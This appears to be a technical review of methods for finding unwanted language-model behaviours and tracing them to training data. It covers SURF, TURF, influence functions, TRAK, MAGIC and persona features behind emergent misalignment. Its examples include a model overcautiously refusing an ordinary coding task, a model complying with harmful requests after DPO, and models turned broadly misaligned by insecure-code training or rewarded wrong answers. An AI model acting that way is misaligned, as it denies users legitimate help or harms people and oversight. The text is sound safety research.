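Language models can fail in ways that no fixed set of labels covers. To use SURF, an auditor has to describe the misplaced behaviour in a rubric, such as "the assistant should not say the user is wrong when the user is correct", with examples of serious and minor violations. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour.

The search works with prompt attributes, short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the format of the answer". Murray and colleagues extracted them from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. Each round has four steps:

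1. The program draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. The program adds the new prompts to a stored list and keeps only those with the highest scores.

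The first round draws attributes at random. After that, the weight of an attribute *a* is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that used it:

$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}s_j\,\mathbf 1[a\in A_j]$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the stored list, $s_j$ is the score of prompt *j*, and $A_j$ is that prompt's set of attributes. Suppose the list holds three prompts. One scored 90 and combined formal wording with weather, one scored 70 and combined formal wording with a list, and one scored 40 and was only about weather. Adding the scores for each attribute gives weights of 160 for formal wording, 130 for weather and 70 for lists, so their probabilities of being drawn in the next round are 44%, 36% and 19%.

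This rule quickly narrows the search. An attribute that appears in none of the stored prompts has a weight of zero, so a search can settle on one kind of failure and miss others. Murray and colleagues therefore typically run 15 searches in parallel, for up to about 20 rounds each.

The searches found odd failures in leading models. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task, apparently because the function names mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle, and answered that the child was a donkey.

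### Why SURF's percentages are not failure rates

For each model and behaviour, Murray and colleagues report what share of 75 final search results violated the rubric. The table shows some of these figures.

| Model | Unneeded code | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
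| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

The 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes only the 75 highest-ranked prompts from the searches, so it doesn't mean that the model refuses every harmless request. Fifteen searches, each with 20 rounds of 360 prompts, would try 108,000 prompts. If a model failed on one prompt in a thousand, even random guessing would find about 108 failures, enough to fill all 75 places.

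Low figures are also ambiguous. The searches rarely found misplaced mathematics, which the researchers say could mean either that the models handle it well or that the search was less effective there. Comparisons between models also need care, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search may be better at finding Tülu 3's faults than those of other models.

The main tests also used no system prompt, although companies normally give their chatbots one. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce. To estimate how often users would encounter a failure, a developer would have to test a random sample of real conversations with the system prompt in place.

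### Matching behaviour to training data with TURF

Once SURF has found a failure, TURF looks for training examples that might have caused it. Before any search, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. The program converts these attributes into embeddings and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

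Suppose a model answers a request to explain a sorting method "in 10 words or less, no code" with a long program. One judge model describes the response without seeing the rubric. A second judge reads the rubric and picks the attributes most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". Murray and colleagues use two judges because a judge that sees the rubric before describing the response tends to write "didn't follow instructions", which would match many unrelated examples.

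TURF then retrieves the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are most similar to the chosen one. It looks at the prompts that went with those responses and counts how often each cluster appears:

$$h(c)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\mathbf 1[\text{prompt } i \text{ has an attribute in cluster } c]$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of retrieved examples. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count. In the sorting example, "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits, "mentions Python" had 312, and "is in Korean" had 3.

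The count doesn't adjust for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset. If 80% of all prompts were polite, politeness would score about 800 for any behaviour. A high count therefore only suggests a trigger, which can be checked, for example, by changing it and testing the model again.

### Faults traced in Tülu 3

In one case, TURF traced Tülu 3's tendency to write code in reply to elaborate language. "Highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" had 831 hits out of 1,000. That count is hard to interpret on its own, but "elucidate" is concentrated in a single coding dataset, which supports the finding.

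A few examples can be enough to create a habit. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data train the model to name Ai2 as its creator, yet it sometimes names Ai2 as the creator of other companies' models too. The matching cluster had 212 hits, compared with 831 for formal language, but it is stronger evidence because prompts about a model's identity were roughly 900 times as common among the matches as in the full dataset.

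In two other cases, the researchers tested the suspected trigger by changing the prompts. One suspected trigger was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. About 23% of the prompts in NuminaMath, a dataset that makes up 6.8% of the SFT data, contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In NuminaMath, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it has to make up the output of any SymPy program it writes.

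Murray and colleagues took questions from another mathematics dataset and added LaTeX without changing the problems. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the SymPy results it made up were often wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers, did not remove this behavior.

The other case concerns logical reasoning. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting information from a passage. These exercises use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and have very short answers. The researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word, and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed only slightly in response length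 and accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence that Tülu 3 responds to the LaTeX and to the style of the questions. The comparison with Qwen2 makes it less likely that the reworded questions were simply harder. But neither experiment shows which dataset caused this behavior, because the researchers did not retrain Tülu 3 without the suspected data, as they did for two other faults.

### Removing or balancing the data

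Tülu 3 sometimes denies true facts about inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. Its training data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model seems to have learned to deny the premise of any question in that format.

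Murray and colleagues trained new models with varying numbers of these denials and of correct answers about real inventions. Either using fewer denials or adding more correct answers reduced the false rejections. Every model still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so the repair preserved the skill that the data were supposed to teach.

Removing the rest of CoCoNot also made models deny true inventions less often, so the 250 examples were only part of the cause. A general tendency to contradict users added to the effect. A developer who looked only for the closest matches to the failing prompt would have missed this.

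A second experiment examined a harmless behavior, which was easier to study. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the responses to prompts in this format contain the phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from all the examples, the trained models never produced it, and deleting it from only some led to intermediate rates that depended on the mixture.

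Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. In Tülu 3, some became stronger and others weaker after DPO or reinforcement learning, with no pattern the researchers could predict. The habits also persisted in the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, although the 8-billion version was the most consistently affected.

Text earlier in a conversation can suppress a spurious habit. Murray and colleagues studied a model that had learned from correct denials of false claims to deny true claims about inventions too. When they put example exchanges before the question, the model denied true claims less often than with no examples, even when every example was a correct denial of a false claim. The model had apparently learned the habit for short questions that open a conversation, so an auditor who tested only long conversations could miss it.

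### Correlation strength and training method

The Tülu 3 experiments changed the data but not the training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. They planted spurious features in 10% or 90% of the training examples.

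The tasks were mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. Some datasets contained an extra feature that correlated with the right answer. Others were too narrow, such as mathematics problems drawn from a restricted range, so a model could do well on them without learning the general method.

Models often did worse at 90% than at 10%, but not always. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematics, while SFT did better on tasks that required a lot of context. The strength of a correlation therefore only partly predicts how much harm it will do, and switching from SFT to preference training won't always help. These were artificial tasks, each with a known feature, so the results don't show which method works best on a real mixture like Tülu 3's.

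### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also compare the two versions' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the differences can reveal the subject of the training data, even on text unrelated to it.

They run both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they calculate the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

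$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big)$$

The researchers then interpret the difference in two ways. They insert it into the model while it reads a special prompt and record which words become likely, and they also steer the fine-tuned model with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

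Minder and colleagues tested how useful these clues are by giving them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others included emergently misaligned models and a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. A grader scored each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, giving 2 for identifying the broad subject and higher scores for getting details right.

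| Information available to the agent | Broad subject identified | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clues and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation clues and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation clues and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The clues helped the agent far more than extra questions did. It identified the preference for cats without asking any questions, although the training data contained only numbers. But it usually found the subject rather than the details. With the clues alone, it detected bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six emergently misaligned models.

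The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction in which the two differ. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the training documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, so the constant signal had been hurting those predictions.

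This also means that more varied data leave weaker traces. When the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal amount of web text, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. Even one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces a lot, though in one small model it also made the model learn the false facts less well. General chat training left little or no trace. The method is therefore promising for checking a model fine-tuned on one subject, but much less so for one trained on a mixture like Tülu 3's. It reveals what the data were about, but not which feature of a prompt triggers a behaviour.

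The change in the weights may carry similar information. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model with LoRA and find the strongest single direction in the change to each block of weights. They argue that this direction will often represent the spurious factor. In the insecure-code data, for example, the tasks vary, but all the responses appear intended to hide the code's flaws.

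Under their assumptions, the match between the strongest direction and the spurious factor, where 1 is perfect, is at least

$$1-\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt r}-\varepsilon_N$$

Here ρ is the strength of the spurious signal relative to the task's, *r* is the number of roughly equal parts that make up the task, and $\varepsilon_N$ is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. If we ignore that error, the match is at least 0.96 when the spurious signal is five times as strong as the task's and the task has 100 parts. When the two signals are equally strong and the task has four parts, the formula gives no guarantee about the match.

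The researchers then discard the fine-tuned model and repeat the fine-tuning from the start, removing the part of each update that lies along the direction they found. In a 32-billion-weight coding model, this eliminated the measured misalignment from training on insecure code and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. These results suggest that the direction matters for the unwanted behaviour, at least in datasets with one dominant flaw. But the calculation always returns a strongest direction, even when the data have no such flaw, and in a narrow dataset that direction could be the task itself, so someone still has to work out what it represents before deciding to remove it.

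## Tracing behaviour to training examples and checking by retraining

Once developers find an unwanted behaviour in a trained model, they may want to know which training examples caused it. TURF looks for examples that resemble the failure, but resemblance doesn't show that they caused it. Data attribution instead tries to work out what the model would have done if those examples had been left out.

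The most direct way to test whether particular training examples cause a behaviour is to remove them and retrain the model, as Murray and colleagues did with some of Tülu 3's data. This works for one suspected group. Testing 50,000 examples one at a time would take 50,000 training runs, and most of the differences would be smaller than the random variation between runs. Attribution methods therefore try to predict the result of retraining.

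### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated this as an ordinary prediction problem. They chose a test picture, trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the training data, and recorded each classifier's output for that picture. They then fitted a formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset *S*:

$$g(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

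Each training example has a fixed weight $\theta_i$, which the formula adds whenever *S* includes that example. The formula has no terms for what the examples contain or how they interact. Fitting penalises large weights, so most end up at zero.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of this data and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over repeated training runs.

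The formula also accurately predicted the effects of removing images deliberately. The researchers removed 10 to 1,280 training images at a time, chosen in several ways, and the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. For about half of the test images they examined, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make newly trained models misclassify the test image.

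These results are strong evidence that a simple sum can describe the effect of training data, at least for small image classifiers. The obstacle is computing time. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, so training 300,000 of them took about a week on eight graphics processors. If one fine-tuning run took a day, 300,000 runs would take more than 800 years on one machine.

### Two duplicates

Adding up the effects of individual examples can go badly wrong when examples repeat one another. Suppose a dataset contains two identical examples that deny a true fact, and either one is enough to teach the model to deny it. The table shows whether the model denies the fact (1) or not (0), and what a datamodel fitted on random halves of the data predicts.

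| Copies in the training data | Actual result | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one example at a time measures zero effect for each. Removing both takes the result from 1 to 0. Someone who added up the separate effects would predict that removing both changes nothing and conclude that neither example mattered.

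The datamodel does better because some of its random halves of the data lack both copies. It gives each copy a weight of 0.5, so it correctly predicts that removing both will lower the result by 1. But it wrongly predicts that removing one will lower the result by 0.5, and no fixed weight per example would give the right prediction in both cases. If the random subsets had contained 90% of the data, at least one copy would nearly always have been present, and the datamodel would have given each a weight of only 0.1.

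Ilyas and colleagues found that small subsets of the training data are better for detecting the influence of large groups of similar examples, and large subsets are better for detecting the influence of a few unusual ones. This matters for language models because post-training datasets often contain thousands of differently worded examples of the same habit.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining by calculating how the model would respond to a tiny change in the importance of one example. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a training example $z_i$ and a measured behaviour φ, the influence is

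$$I_i=-\nabla_\theta\phi^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $L(z_i)$ is the model's loss on the example, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$ shows how that loss changes with each of the model's weights θ. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. A single example can move the weights only slightly in directions where this average loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise it, but can move them further where it is almost flat. $\nabla_\theta\phi$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

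Suppose a model has a single weight, the example's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4 and the behaviour's gradient is 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Removing one of *n* examples is the same as lowering its importance by 1/*n*, so with 1,000 examples the behaviour should fall by about 0.0015. If the curvature were 0.5, it should fall by 0.012.

The formula is accurate for simple models whose loss has a single minimum that training reaches. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation for language models is EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues used in 2023.

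### TRAK and the subset-prediction score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a cheaper approximation. They treat the trained network as if it were a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its output, which reduces the problem to one that statisticians already know how to solve. They then use a random projection to compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a much shorter list, φ. In the basic version, the score of training example *i* for a test example *z* is

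$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{T}(\Phi^{T}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The matrix Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and its inverse term replaces the Hessian. The term $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example *i*, so examples with a high $p_i$ receive low scores. TRAK averages the calculation over several models trained on random subsets, partly to handle duplicates, and then sets small scores to zero.

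To compare attribution methods, the researchers used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets. They retrain the model on *m* subsets and compare the actual outputs *f* with the predicted outputs $\hat f$:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)\big],\ \big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big]\Big)$$

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, so a perfect score is 1. Between 100 and 500 retrained models are usually enough to estimate it. On this measure, TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

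A high LDS doesn't guarantee that a method can guide filtering. LDS is measured on random subsets of the training data, which leave out helpful and harmful examples in similar proportions, whereas a developer wants to remove examples that all push the model's behaviour in the same direction. The score also uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure errors in the predicted size of an effect.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's ranking of training examples by influence can differ greatly from the true ranking. TRAK still separates examples with very large influence from those with very little, so it is suitable for finding candidates but not for deciding which of two strong candidates matters more. The main proofs apply to models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most fine-tuned language models.

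### Differentiating through the training run

The most accurate recent methods calculate the influence exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example an adjustable importance $w_i$, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the example is removed. They then treat the whole training run as one long function of these numbers and calculate its derivative. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples *R* is

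$$\Delta\approx-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The calculation works backwards from the finished model through every training step, measuring how the examples in each batch affected the final output. Storing the model at every step would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which recomputes many of the intermediate states. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues introduced REPLAY in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) and applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights.

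Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random seed, because no score assigned to the training examples can account for differences between seeds. MAGIC therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data. A developer who wants to know how the data usually affect a model would have to repeat the calculation with several seeds and average the results.

When the researchers removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and no better than chance on Gemma. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which was designed to predict an average over seeds, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

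MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because it assumes that the effect of removing an example stays the same whatever else is missing. For the two duplicates, its scores could both be close to zero. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data cause small, regular changes in the result, and many standard procedures have to be modified to meet this requirement.

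For one test question, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as training. But MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for every question, so the older methods are faster when there are many questions. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this time with SPELL, which measures combinations of questions and estimates the individual results from them. The table shows the LDS for 500 questions after removing 1% of the data.

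| Backward passes through training | CIFAR-10 classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods, but reducing the number of backward passes tenfold still lost more than half of the accuracy. This drop in accuracy may matter less for someone studying a trait, who often needs only the influence on an average over test prompts. One backward pass can give that influence exactly for any number of prompts. However, the measurement must be differentiable, such as the loss on a set of sycophantic replies. A judge model's rating of the trained model's own replies couldn't be used directly.

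Another approach is to prepare for many possible deletions in advance. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that predictions of a deletion's effect can be made as accurate as desired if training is stable in a particular mathematical sense. The storage needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much storage. So far, only a small set of experiments on a tiny language model supports the stability assumption.

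### Attribution to a concept

All of these methods need a precise measurement to trace back to training examples, and the usual choice, the loss on one test response, can be a poor measure of a trait. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov used influence functions to look for artefacts in text datasets, and the most influential examples often shared many words with the test text. A developer investigating malice in a model's response might be shown documents that only mention the same objects as the response.

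*Concept Influence*, by Kowal and colleagues, replaces the test response's loss with the strength of a trait vector *v* in the model's activations *a*:

$$I_v(z_i)=\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{test})\big)^{T}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

In one case, a model trained on misaligned opinions gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the response to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was the "evil" vector instead, the training data identified was mainly about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

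The researchers also derived two shortcuts. Leaving out the Hessian and some of the gradient terms gives the projection difference, the same quantity that forecasters use before training. Leaving out the model's own response as well gives what they call a vector filter, which measures only how strongly a training response expresses the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The full method also needs a separate, compute-intensive calculation of the inverse Hessian.

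To check the scores, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that were half harmless and half flawed, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The full method reduced the unwanted traits more than ordinary influence functions did. The shortcuts worked well when the flaw resembled the trait, as with misaligned opinions. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which don't sound malicious.

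On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, the vector filter did best. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The filter therefore helped, although the evil score was low even without it.

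### Removing and reversing 30,000 preference pairs

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that DPO had introduced by accident in Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also specified a format, such as a 50-word limit on a message spreading lies about a competitor. It still refused when the format instruction was left out.

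They collected 150 such prompts and ran the pre-DPO model on both the old refusals and the new harmful answers. The average difference in its activations between the two gave a direction for the change in behaviour. They then calculated a similar difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

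They then changed the data, repeated DPO from the same starting model and tested the result on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower mathematics or instruction-following scores, but swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model as judge. The activation method also gave the largest reduction at 30,000 pairs, though the other two did better when the researchers removed only a small number.

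Retraining makes this much stronger evidence than a ranking alone. But 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset, so the experiment identifies a large group that contributed to the fault without showing what any one pair did. The method also needs a model that has already learned the behaviour, so it can only explain faults that are already known.

### What a ranking leaves unexplained

Ranking training examples by their influence on a behaviour always puts some example first. If the model had learned to refuse more often, the same procedure would have put refusals at the top. A ranking can therefore look like an explanation even when the top examples are not unusual.

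In the lowest-ranked pairs on Goodfire's list, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. These pairs scored as low as −0.63 for their match with the behaviour's direction, while the highest-ranked pair scored 0.59, so the dataset contained examples that opposed the fault as clearly as others supported it. When Goodfire grouped the training pairs without choosing a behaviour first, one group consisted of pairs that favoured refusal on requests where the model had still learned to comply. Showing that the top pairs encouraged compliance doesn't explain why the opposing pairs failed to prevent it.

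Suppose 600 training pairs each push a model towards compliance by one unit and 500 each push it away by one unit, leaving a net push of 100 units towards compliance. Removing 100 supporting pairs or adding 100 opposing ones would cancel the net push, and no supporting pair is more responsible for it than the others. The balance between the two groups explains the net push. To estimate that balance, a developer has to add up the positive and negative scores across the whole dataset, so the scores need to be the right size as well as in the right order.

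Even a correct total might not be enough, because examples can interact and the model's starting point matters. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that preference data that reinforced Olmo 3's existing caution had a larger effect than the same data with the preferences reversed. If OLMo 2 is similar, the opposing pairs had an advantage but were still outweighed, which makes the result harder to explain.

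A behaviour may also not depend on any small group of training examples. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) examined how networks learn concepts in their hidden layers and found that no small set of examples was critical. Removing the most important examples made little difference because, as with duplicates but on a much larger scale, the networks could learn the same concept from the remaining examples.

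### When filtering disappoints

Rosser and Lee's work on Olmo 3 suggests that many ordinary chatbot habits are like this. They took the model from just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They looked for the sources of habits such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue and using bold text.

Before relying on their attribution methods, the researchers tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method selected 6,000 examples to remove, and they retrained the model on the rest.

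| How the examples were selected | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The methods clearly worked when one source of data was responsible for a habit, except for EK-FAC, which was only slightly better than random selection. On the real SFT data, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples for a habit generally reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusal.

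In a further test, the researchers trained the model only on programming examples, or only on reasoning problems, and many of the same conversational habits still appeared. They favour the explanation that the model had already learned these habits before SFT, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out by making it act like an assistant. Olmo 3's earlier training included instruction data, some of it from Tülu 3. Even before SFT, the model often showed these habits when the researchers gave it the beginning of an assistant's answer to continue.

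Refusal fits this explanation because SFT did seem to teach it. When the researchers added the examples most associated with refusal back to the programming data, refusals returned. Adding examples back gives better evidence than removal alone, since it shows the examples could produce the behaviour in a dataset that otherwise lacked it. The habit of validating feelings is harder to explain, because SFT seemed to teach that too but filtering didn't remove it.

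Alternatively, the cause may be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Some deliberately planted effects persist even after researchers remove every example that appears related to them. In a reply to Rosser and Lee, one researcher suggested that many small features of the text that people can't interpret may together call up a particular persona. One of the study's authors thought the text might instead lean slightly in one direction, in ways a specialist could recognise. Filtering would fail in either case, so the filtering experiments can't show which explanation is right.

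The result for bold text is less certain. The researchers found that removing bold formatting from training examples did not make the model use it less, but another reader's quick replication suggested that removing it from the right examples does. In that replication, the model also used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that different test questions might explain the discrepancy.

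Goodfire's larger reductions don't necessarily conflict with these findings. The fault in OLMo 2 concerned refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could also reduce by filtering, and DPO had introduced it between two saved versions of the model. Filtering seems most likely to work when the behaviour comes from a particular training stage and from examples that can be identified. A developer can test the first condition by measuring the behaviour before that stage, and the second by comparing the effect of removing those examples with the effect of removing the same amount of data at random.

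## Whether a predicted change is a general trait

A developer may correctly forecast that a dataset will make a model give misaligned answers to eight test questions. Whether the model will also misbehave on other prompts depends on how the behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. Researchers have proposed two accounts of this spread in emergent misalignment. In one, training selects a persona, a character the model can imitate, and the model then answers all kinds of prompts as that character. In the other, the behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the model represents as similar to the training data. Forecasting a general trait from a few test questions is much more reliable if the persona account is right.

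### Selecting a persona

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many real people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they will write. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this view to predict the side effects of training. They ask what sort of character would give a certain response to a prompt, and expect training on that example to make the Assistant more like that character.

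The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the response, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{malicious}\mid x,y)}{\Pr(\text{helpful}\mid x,y)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{malicious})}{\Pr(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{\Pr(y\mid x,\text{malicious})}{\Pr(y\mid x,\text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious, and that a malicious programmer would write insecure code 90% of the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each example of insecure code multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so the probability rises to 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. If the user asks for insecure code, both would write it about equally often, so the odds would hardly change. Fine-tuning changes a model more slowly and less regularly than this, but the calculation shows why Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for vulnerable code, might have removed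 the effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on 44 test prompts. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

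Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written response, yet the model became broadly misaligned. They infer that the model probably already had a representation of misaligned behaviour that training could strengthen. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to the model as another character, such as "AntiGPT".

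Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while steering one model with a single feature produced them 62% of the time. Among the features that changed most during fine-tuning, those the researchers chose for their meaning, such as sarcasm or manipulation, were far better at causing misalignment than those picked at random. But only one in five of the chosen features caused it, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. Different features produced different kinds of misalignment, including delusions of grandeur and rigid views about gender, so there seems to be more than one harmful persona.

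The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account could explain this, because a villainous answer in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain is. But the questions and answers also look more like the test prompts, so the similarity account could explain the result too.

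### Spreading to similar prompts

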